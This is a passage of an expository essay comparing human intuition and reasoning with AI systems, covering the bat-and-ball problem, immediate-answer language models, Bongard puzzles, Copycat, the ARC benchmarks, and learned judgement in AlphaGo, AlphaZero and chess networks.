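A few minutes of explanation helped more with the bat-and-ball problem than a whole course helps many physics students, who still think an upward force acts on a rising coin. This is probably because people who say ten cents already understand prices, addition and "more than", and most have solved similar equations at school. Boissin and colleagues conclude that they only need to see which of these applies, whereas a student who believes in impetus has to change her concept of force. So an intuition can change quickly when the concepts behind it are sound, and a change in someone's first answer is not in itself evidence of conceptual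 change.

### When a language model must answer at once

A language model can answer the same problem immediately or after extended reasoning, so experimenters can compare the two answers much as they compare people's first and final answers. A model that answers immediately has to do all the arithmetic in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out steps first, each step becomes part of the input for the next. It can write that 2x is 0.10 and then use that line to get x, the price of the ball, as a person does with pencil and paper.

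Early language models made mistakes similar to people's. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave a series of OpenAI's models new problems based on the cognitive reflection test, along with trick questions containing a false assumption. Among the earlier models, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often than smaller ones, but the ChatGPT models of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered correctly. The ChatGPT models tended to write out their steps, and they remained accurate even when the experimenters prevented this. They may have improved because they were larger, or because they were trained on people's ratings or on more puzzles of this kind.

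The original problem is now a poor test for a language model because the puzzle and its solution, five cents, appear all over the internet. A better test is the control version, where the bat costs exactly a dollar and a model that is repeating what it has seen will wrongly say five cents. In 2025 Kai Yan and colleagues built a similar set of school-level problems, changing a phrase in each so that the well-known solution no longer applied. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both use extended reasoning, lost up to about 60 per cent of their performance. Writing out steps doesn't help much if the model starts from the familiar problem instead of the one it was given. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the result shows how such an error can arise but not how common it is today.

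Models' immediate answers have also improved. At the end of 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured how well models could solve fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing any steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a strong school student three and a half minutes, as estimated by a language model. The length of problem that models could solve about half the time, measured this way, had doubled roughly every nine months. Models can now immediately answer some problems that they once had to work through in writing, much as a child comes to know 7 × 8 by heart.

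### Is a language model "System 1"?

Many writers describe language models as having only Type 1 processing, which Kahneman called "System 1" in his popular book. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark in his Nobel lecture that such models "excel at modelling human intuition rather than human reasoning". They also cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has called for models with something like System 2. In their comparison, intuition and language models both recognise patterns, learn from many examples, give fluent answers with no visible grounds and fail when something is really new. Reasoning, they say, follows rules that people can inspect, and it can correct itself. They call the comparison a metaphor and support it with argument, not tests of models.

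The metaphor fits in some ways. A model that answers at once can't show its reasons, and wording that resembles a familiar problem can mislead it. Its fluency is little evidence that it is right. The same is true of a person who says ten cents and thinks that 92 per cent of people would agree with her.

But it describes extended reasoning badly. A model that uses it can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, the kind of self-correction that Rosenbacke and colleagues say language models lack. The mathematical proofs that machines found in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the claim that they fail on anything new. The same network that gives immediate answers also predicts every word of the reasoning, so the reasoning is a long series of immediate predictions, each of which can use the earlier ones. Descartes described deduction similarly, as a chain of steps that the mind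 grasps one at a time.

The two types of processing also differ in people partly because working memory holds so little. A language model has the whole problem and everything it has written in its input, so it has different limits. For a model, the more useful distinction is between what it can compute in one pass and what it needs many passes to compute.

### Models built to give only first answers

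In 2026 several developers began building models that cannot reason in writing. TypeSafe AI named them System One models, after Kahneman's term, and released the first, Jev. A program sends such a model a description of a situation and a list of questions with their possible answers. The model returns a probability for each answer and generates no text. A shop might send a customer's complaint and ask which department should handle it and whether the customer is threatening to leave.

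Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, describe an open model of this kind. They named it after the Bongard picture puzzles, but the connection goes no further than the name. One half of the network reads the situation once, and the other half takes each question separately and compares it with that reading. A small final part gives each possible answer a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

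probability of answer i = e^(z of answer i) ÷ sum of e^z over all the answers

With three answers that score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Ding and colleagues started with a Google language model and trained 7.09 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, in three stages. In the first, the model learned from 27 million judgements whose answers were known or came from other models. Its answers still depended a good deal on wording, and it got only 75.7 per cent right when the questions were rephrased. In the second stage, it learned to form similar internal representations of inputs that belong together, such as a question and the content of its answer. Its accuracy on rephrased questions rose to 85.9 per cent, and its accuracy on questions turned into their logical opposites rose from 44.8 to 71.1 per cent. This stage also included further ordinary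 training, so the new representations may not explain all of the improvement.

In the third stage the model learned from consequences in games, simulated businesses and computer tasks. It predicted the outcomes of possible actions, took the action that looked best, and trained on what the available actions led to. Each prediction received a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61, one that predicts 50 per cent has 0.69, and one that predicts 99 per cent has 1.39. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches the real frequency, so overconfidence raises it. This training is close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which are regular surroundings and clear feedback.

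Ding and colleagues tested Bongard on the 23,900 decisions in DecisionBench and measured an accuracy of 78.05 per cent, the fourth highest of 61 systems. Jev scored 72.0 per cent and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna scored 69.9 per cent. On average, Bongard's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about six percentage points, compared with 13 for Jev. Bongard typically answered a short question in 36 milliseconds.

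Ding and colleagues also asked eight chatbots to make random choices, 40 times each. Four of them called heads on every coin toss, and seven nearly always chose 7 on a ten-sided die. Bongard, which gives probabilities instead of choosing, gave heads a probability of exactly 50 per cent. Evidently, you can't always tell from a chatbot's first answer that other answers are equally good.

Bongard produces no text, so it can't explain its judgements, even badly. The only way to find out what it relied on is to change the situation and see whether the answer changes. Ding and colleagues altered one fact in each of a set of artificial situations with rules that the model hadn't met, and it was right both before and after the change in 98.3 per cent of cases. Checking worked solutions is among the tasks it does worst, because it tends to accept wrong ones. People make the same mistake when they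 accept ten cents as the price of the ball.

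## Bongard problems and finding a new concept from a few examples

People who say that the ball costs ten cents already have every concept they need to find the right answer, but people solving the puzzles of the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard sometimes lack one they need. His book *Pattern Recognition*, published in English in 1970, contains 100 of these puzzles. Each has six drawings on the left that fit an unstated rule and six on the right that don't, and the solver has to put the rule into words. The drawings on the right may lack the property that those on the left share, or they may share a different one.

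*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) uses problems 9 and 19 as examples. Problem 9 is easy because the shapes on the left have smooth outlines and those on the right have rough ones, which is a familiar distinction. In problem 19, a solver might first describe the drawings as blobs, some fat and some thin. She checks size, number and roundness, but none of them separates the two sides. Then she notices that one blob narrows in the middle, like a peanut. She looks at the others again and finds that they all have a narrow part, or "neck", including some that had just looked lopsided. Having a neck can't be the rule, because the blobs on both sides have one. But now she can ask which way each neck runs, and it is horizontal on the left and vertical on the right.

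She could not have asked about the direction of the neck at the start, because her first descriptions did not include direction, and she had to find that feature before she could see the rule. Averaging the examples, which may be how people learn a category of dot patterns, would not help her, because the average of six such blobs is a smudge.

The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed Bongard's puzzles at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He thought a solver cannot first see the drawings and then reason about them, because what she sees depends on the concepts she is using, and she chooses those concepts based on what she has seen so far. So she describes the drawings tentatively, compares the descriptions, and redescribes the drawings when the comparison fails. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) say that the left-hand drawings in problem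 52 may seem to be about curves until the solver looks at the right-hand ones. All the drawings contain arrows, which point in different directions on the left and in the same direction on the right.

In 1992 Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French criticised programs that found analogies, such as the one between the solar system and the atom, in descriptions that people had written for them. The three thought the hard part was deciding what mattered, which the people writing the descriptions had already done. Hofstadter and Bergson both wanted concepts fluid enough to adapt to what they describe, but only Hofstadter thought he could program them.

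### How Copycat revises a concept

In the 1980s Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. This fails for *xyz* because nothing comes after *z*. Some people wrap around to *a*, but Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat an alphabet that stops at *z* to make it find another answer.

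Copycat has a network of concepts, such as "first", "last", "leftmost", "rightmost", "successor", "predecessor" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and a short link means that one concept can easily replace the other. Concepts become active when the program finds instances of them, and activation spreads along the links, much as in Bowers and his colleagues' account of word triads.

Copycat runs many small pieces of code called codelets. One might detect that *b* follows *a*, another might add a tentative link between *a* in one string and *x* in the other, and a third might break up a group that an earlier codelet made. Copycat picks the next codelet at random, with urgent ones more likely to be chosen. Codelets often build conflicting structures, and Copycat usually keeps the stronger one.

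Copycat uses a number, which Hofstadter and Mitchell called the temperature, to measure how badly the structures it has built so far fit together. It chooses almost at random when the temperature is high, and so explores many possibilities, but nearly always chooses whatever looks strongest when the temperature is low.

A run on *xyz* might go as follows.

1. Codelets find that both strings go up the alphabet one letter at a time. They match *a* with *x*, *b* with *y* and *c* with *z*, and describe the change from *abc* to *abd* as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". The temperature falls.
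2. Copycat tries to replace *z* with its successor and fails. It raises the temperature to the maximum and makes the concept "last" highly active, because *z* is the last letter of the alphabet.
3. Activation spreads from "last" to its opposite, "first". A codelet now describes *a* as the first letter of the alphabet. This was true all along, but it had not mattered.
4. A codelet proposes that *a* corresponds to *z*. For the match to work, "first" has to become "last" and "leftmost" has to become "rightmost". Hofstadter and Mitchell called such a replacement a slippage.
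5. Both slippages are between opposites, so the concept "opposite" becomes active and shortens every link of that kind, including the one between "successor" and "predecessor". Suppose that the chance of a slippage is 100 minus the length of the link, as a percentage. If the link shrinks from 80 to 32, the chance rises from 20 to 68 per cent.
6. The rule is now "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*.

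Many people find *wyz* the most satisfying answer, because one string starts at the beginning of the alphabet and goes up while the other starts at the end and goes down. If only "rightmost" slips to "leftmost", the answer is *yyz*, which seems half finished. In Mitchell's tests, Copycat usually answered *xyd*, replacing the last letter with *d*, and found *wyz* in only about one run in ten. But its final temperature was lowest, on average, when it answered *wyz*. The temperature was therefore a little like the feeling that three words belong together, since it indicated that the parts fitted but not how.

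Copycat shows in detail how a failure can change which concepts seem relevant, and how one slippage can make others easier. However, the network returns to its original state after each run. Hofstadter and Mitchell also supplied every concept in it. Copycat can replace "successor" with "predecessor" because they linked the two, but it could not have come up with "neck".

Language models can also solve such analogies. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on letter strings and several other kinds of analogy. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then repeated the letter problems with a scrambled alphabet, which they showed to the solver. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, as one would expect if they relied on familiarity with the normal alphabet. Webb and his colleagues replied that the models had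 trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the scrambled problems. The dispute was about whether failing to apply a concept shows that a solver lacks it, and the same question comes up with picture puzzles.

### People and models on Bongard's problems

In *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), Wüst and colleagues gave problems 2 to 100 to people and to several models that accept images. People solved about 47 of the 99 on average, and the five best solvers averaged about 63. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43. Langenfeld and colleagues later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 44, and GPT-4o, which solved 24. They then tried to improve these scores by combining reasoning in words with programs.

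In their method, a model first receives all twelve drawings and proposes twelve possible rules. For six of these, it also receives the solutions to the three preceding problems, because Bongard ordered the problems so that earlier ones prepare the solver for later ones. For the other six, it receives three random solutions.

The model then tests each rule by writing short programs that sort the drawings. In Problem 11, which contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, a program can measure compactness as 4π × area ÷ perimeter², which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. But the program also needs a cut-off, and neither a person nor a model can easily guess the right number. So the model gives only a likely range, and a standard search procedure tries 15 values to find the one that sorts the drawings best. The method fits the programs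 on ten drawings and holds out one from each side. It accepts a program that sorts at least nine of the ten correctly, and uses the best programs to sort the two held-out drawings. If no program is good enough, the model compares the drawings and reasons in words.

With this method Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 problems and GPT-4o solved 31. Some of the gain may come from having twelve guesses to choose from, whatever the method of choosing. But when Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude the correct rule and asked it only to sort drawings, programs did better than words on spatial rules (79 per cent against 74) and worse on rules about number (76 against 88). To count the parts of a drawing, a program must first divide it into parts, and the right division differs from one drawing to the next.

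The method still failed when the solver had to combine familiar concepts into a new one. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc in the left-hand images and on the convex side in the right-hand images. The models did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes, but none of the rules they proposed here combined the two ideas. People usually solved this problem.

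As with the bat-and-ball problem, a model may remember the published solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides and asking the models to sort the drawings again. Accuracy hardly changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 per cent for Claude and from 77.5 to 77.1 for GPT-4o. They concluded that memorisation does not fully explain the results. That is reasonable for sorting, but the models were given the correct rule in this test. A model that remembered the solution to problem 19 as "horizontal neck, vertical neck" would sort just as well after the swap, and would still have an unfair advantage when asked to find the rule.

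New pictures of the old concepts are a better check. Pawlonka and colleagues used image generators to make 5,400 puzzles from 49 of these concepts, so that "vertical" might appear as a tree, a building or a standing person. They asked four open-weight models to pick the right concept from a list. The best chose correctly 91 per cent of the time from two options but only 57 per cent from sixteen. Two others scored 19 per cent from sixteen, where guessing would give 6 per cent. All four did better than chance, but picking a concept from sixteen is much easier than coming up with it unaided.

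These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the nearest evidence for later ones comes from other visual puzzles. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 53 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for 17 other models. Their averages on the five parts of the test ranged from 35 to 72 per cent, so seeing the relevant features was still a weakness in the middle of 2026. In *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) used another test with several kinds of puzzle, on which people scored 88 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 40. A small open model that they trained on the same kinds of puzzle scored 74.

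### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Li and colleagues' small model improved because it had practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a French software engineer, argued that for this reason skill is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more examples. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure for one task is

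intelligence = skill × difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how much the task differs from what the system has encountered before. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at the same task, each starting with 2 units of built-in knowledge. If one needed 8 units of experience and the other 98, the first is ten times as intelligent on this measure. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real person or model, so Chollet also designed a test meant to hold them constant.

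The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples, usually two to five, of an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver works out the rule and then builds the output for a new input, square by square. In one puzzle, the rule is to pick out the least common object. The puzzles assume only what Chollet considered basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that grids contain objects and that objects can be counted, moved and reflected. Since every puzzle has its own rule, practice on one should help little with the next.

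Progress was slow at first and then very fast. The winning program in the 2024 competition solved 55.5 per cent of the private puzzles, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Chollet and colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules, and the 2025 winner scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent. The strongest commercial models, which don't have to meet the competition's limits on computing, now score 90 to 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

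Most of the successful systems propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that turn the example inputs into outputs, and another step inspects and corrects their answers. This is close to Langenfeld and colleagues' method for Bongard problems, but much more reliable on grids, where a program can read the colour of each square exactly.

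In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they built without a neural network. It looks for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most briefly. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest which operations to try, and a search combines and tests them. The detectors correspond to a fire commander's recognition, and the search to his mental simulation. The solver scored 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, but it needed only 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each.

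By Chollet's definition, some of the low scores are more impressive than the high ones. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 adjustable weights, learned only from the puzzle it was solving and still solved between 20 and 34 per cent of puzzles from the original ARC. The large models have had far more experience, probably including ARC itself. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the competitions, reported that a Google model used the test's usual code for turning numbers into colours in its written reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

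### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of puzzles becomes a less useful test as developers train on more material like it. In March 2026 they released a third version of their test, made of small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal. By playing, she has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with the number people needed on their first try, and 100 per cent means doing at least as well as people on every level.

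The best model scored 0.51 per cent at the launch and 7.78 per cent in July. The scores were low partly because of how the test ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing the models. Their system, Schema, is named after Kant's term for a rule that connects an abstract concept with what we perceive. It makes the model decide which parts of the picture are objects and what can change about them, then write the game's rules as a program. Schema checks the program against every move so far, and the model revises the program when a prediction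 fails. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without Schema and 95 per cent with it. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter complained that programmers decided what the objects were for their programs, whereas here the model decides and can revise its choice.

By September a model could do much of this without such help. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reported that the model wrote down each game as a set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track what was happening. It used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The table shows recent scores in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and in the other it also keeps its reasoning.

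| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The right-hand column seems to be the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. On that basis, the best models now learn an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person does. But this comparison counts only moves, and Chollet's definition also counts what the learner starts with. Nobody has a good way to compare a person's lifetime of experience, and whatever evolution has built in, with a model's training on most of the text on the internet.

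The rules of these games are new to the player, but a person can describe them in familiar terms such as keys, doors and walls. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether a system can create new ideas instead of only applying known ones.

### Right answers from the wrong concept

A solver can get a puzzle right without using the concept its designer had in mind. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the tallest object", and in every example the tallest object happens to have the highest colour number. A solver that keeps the object with the highest colour number will give the correct output, but will fail when someone changes the colours.

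*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Mitchell and two colleagues, groups ARC-style puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A person who solves one puzzle about inside and outside will probably solve the others in the group, while a program that relies on an incidental feature of the first puzzle probably won't. People did much better than the programs of the time.

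Later models got many more of the grids right, so researchers also asked for the rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by asking for both an output grid and a rule in plain language, and people judged whether each rule captured the intended idea. When the models read the grids as lists of numbers, the best were about as accurate as people, but accuracy alone overstated their ability because their rules relied on superficial shortcuts considerably more often than people's rules did. When the models saw the grids as images, accuracy alone understated their ability, because many of their rules were right even though far more of their output grids were wrong.

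The rule a language model states, like any explanation it gives, may not be the one it used. If the rule is a program that produces the answer, as in the Bongard method, the stated rule is the one used. A bad program can still give the right answers for the wrong reasons, but anyone can read it and see why.

People take shortcuts too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers that more than 1,700 people gave to the original ARC puzzles. They started from a program that implements the correct rule, had a language model make small changes to it, and kept any changed program that reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. These programs accounted for about half of the wrong answers.

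On puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs behind the wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. When LeGris and colleagues used the same procedure to reproduce right answers, the programs became only 5 per cent shorter, so the method's preference for short programs explains little of the difference. People seem to settle for rules that are too simple. About 21 per cent of the wrong answers that the researchers could account for came from a rule that fitted only some of the examples. In the puzzle about the least common object, some people chose the rightmost object, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. These rules often fitted the first example or the first few, as if people had found a rule early and stopped checking, which resembles accepting ten cents as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

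Four configurations of open models made the same kinds of mistake, to a degree that depended on how much they reasoned. But a program that reproduces a person's answer may not be the rule that person had in mind. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer.

In 1.7 per cent of the cases they could account for, the person's rule fitted every example but gave an answer that counted as wrong. Those people had not reasoned badly, because a few examples always fit more than one rule, and the designer's rule is correct only because most people find it the natural one. The same is true of Bongard's drawings, and Langenfeld and colleagues accept any rule that separates the two sides. So when a model gets the right answer from an unintended concept, it matters whether its rule fits all the examples. If it does, the model has found a different concept, which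 may work as well as the intended one until there is a case where the two concepts give different answers.

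## Learned judgement in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote Copycat's concepts by hand. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that programmers could not produce an expert's intuition this way. He thought that learners start with rules and end with a grasp of whole situations, and in *Mind over Machine* (1986) he and his brother Stuart applied this view to chess. They argued that an expert who has to state her rules tends to fall back on the ones she learned as a beginner, such as the values of the pieces. Every rule also has exceptions, and any rules for spotting the exceptions have exceptions of their own.

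The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He still did better than a slightly weaker master who had no sums to do. The test involved only one player, but it suggests that strong players can choose good moves with very little working memory, as one would expect if they recognise positions.

If Dreyfus was right, nobody could build a grandmaster-level chess program by interviewing grandmasters and programming their answers. But his argument left open two other ways to build one. A machine might win without anything like intuition. IBM's Deep Blue did this in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Or a machine might learn from experience, as people do, without anyone writing down what it learned. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother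 accepted that their objection to rules did not apply to neural networks, but they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as a person does.

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody could write a good formula for judging which player is ahead, whereas in chess adding up the values of the pieces is a reasonable start.

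### First impressions and search

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used two kinds of neural network: a policy network, which gives each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from that position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero combined both jobs in one network and learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

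These outputs come straight from a network, so they are first impressions. The programs test them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. On each visit, the search follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and the network estimates the chance of winning there. The search adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's rule for choosing which move to follow. At each position the search takes the move with the highest score, where

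score = average value so far + c × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability that the policy gave the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and there are only two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. B is in fact better, and the search always finds a 40 per cent chance of winning after A and 60 per cent after B. An untried move has a value of 0, so the search starts with A, which has the higher prior.

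| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | A |
| A 9, B 0 | 0.640 | 0.600 | A |
| A 10, B 0 | 0.630 | 0.632 | B |
| A 10, B 1 | 0.641 | 0.932 | B |
| A 10, B 8 | 0.709 | 0.694 | A |

For the first ten visits, the search follows the first impression and picks A. As A's bonus shrinks and B's grows, the search eventually tries B, and B's score jumps because the move turns out to be good. After 100 visits, B has had about 66 and A about 34. The program plays the move with the most visits, so it plays B. If B's prior had been much lower, the search would have taken far longer to try it.

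### How search retrains the network

The program then uses the search to correct the network. In AlphaZero's training, the policy learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so its target here is 34 per cent for A and 66 per cent for B. The penalty is −0.34 × ln(p of A) − 0.66 × ln(p of B), where p is the probability that the policy gives the move. At the original 80 and 20 per cent the penalty is 1.14, and it is lowest, at 0.64, when the probabilities match the shares. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this penalty and to bring the value estimate closer to the result of the game. In similar positions, the network will then give B a higher probability before any search, and the search can spend its visits looking further ahead.

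Human players also come to see at a glance what they once had to work out, and people who solved several versions of the bat-and-ball problem began to get their first answers right. In AlphaZero, anyone can follow this process step by step. The process works only if the search finds something the network had missed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that very short searches mostly repeat the network's initial preference, so they produce many positions to learn from but little new information about which moves are good.

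The most famous move to go against first impressions is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge. Players conventionally believed that such a move gave away too much territory at that stage, and commentators at first thought it might be a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. AlphaGo won the game.

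AlphaGo's network could estimate what people would play because it had learned from human games. Its search and its estimates of who would win must have outweighed that prediction. With an expert's hunch, by contrast, recognition usually suggests the move and analysis checks it. The program's only available reasons for the move were the continuations it had examined and its estimates of them. A single move is also weak evidence of a new concept, because someone who has a concept can recognise further cases of it.

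### Strong chess without search

If training turns search into quick judgement, a network should play well without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a closely related idea in chess. Its largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict the evaluations that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, gave to 15 billion moves. It chose each move from its predictions for the legal moves, without looking further ahead. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895.

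Ratings of this kind, called Elo ratings, predict results, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. But a rating depends on which opponents the player has faced. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. They avoid calling such networks grandmasters, because ratings for fast online games run higher than those for games over a board, and nobody has tested the networks in long games against strong people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. The paper's evidence from games against people was a 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100, who would be far below grandmaster level.

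These networks can still make judgements that used to be hard for engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. An engine that counts pieces may score the position as winning for the other side, because its search never reaches a definite draw. The network in that study found the only move that led to the fortress and judged the position a draw.

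A network's quick answer can also be worse than one it computed along the way. Miłosz and colleagues describe research on a network from the Leela family whose middle layers often find the winning move in a puzzle before the last layer replaces it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. When the network could search up to 2,048 positions, it found the right first move in 99.1 per cent of them. Preferring safer moves may help in ordinary games, where few positions contain a winning combination, but it makes the network worse at puzzles.

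Training on puzzles doesn't fix this. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a Leela network on puzzles alone. It improved more at puzzles than any other version they tried, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 points, which gave it an expected score of about 18 per cent against the original. Their preferred method, in which the network played against itself without search, raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent without weakening its play. Chess skill evidently includes a sense of which positions call for a combination, and a network can't learn that from puzzles alone, because every puzzle has one.

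### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether a program that had never seen a human game would form the concepts people use. They trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps, saving copies along the way, and examined each copy with simple formulas called probes. A probe takes the numbers in one layer of the network, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. They looked for the weights that best reproduced a human concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. They fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. If a probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains that information in a simple form.

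For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The information usually built up over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also checked how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The number of pieces mattered first, and the relative values of the pieces settled near those in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter later.

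Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, who co-wrote the study, compared games between the copies before he saw these results. He thought that the copy at 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely, and that the one at 32,000 valued them well and won by exploiting the difference. The later copy won all 100 of their games. He thought the copy at 64,000 steps was better at judging attacks on the king, and the one at 128,000 better still at judging which attacks would succeed.

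AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down, whereas recorded human games began with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and became more varied. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come mostly from good players, while AlphaZero's games include those it played as a beginner. Chance also affected what AlphaZero learned. In a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. In one training run AlphaZero gave the first a probability of 93 per cent and the second 2 per cent, and in another it gave them 6 and 89 per cent.

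A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. The link with AlphaZero's estimate of who would win is better evidence of use, though it is still a correlation. The later layers are also harder to explain in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-weight network that plays without search. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They think the deeper layers drift towards alien concepts. The layers may also simply drop information the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move.

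### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

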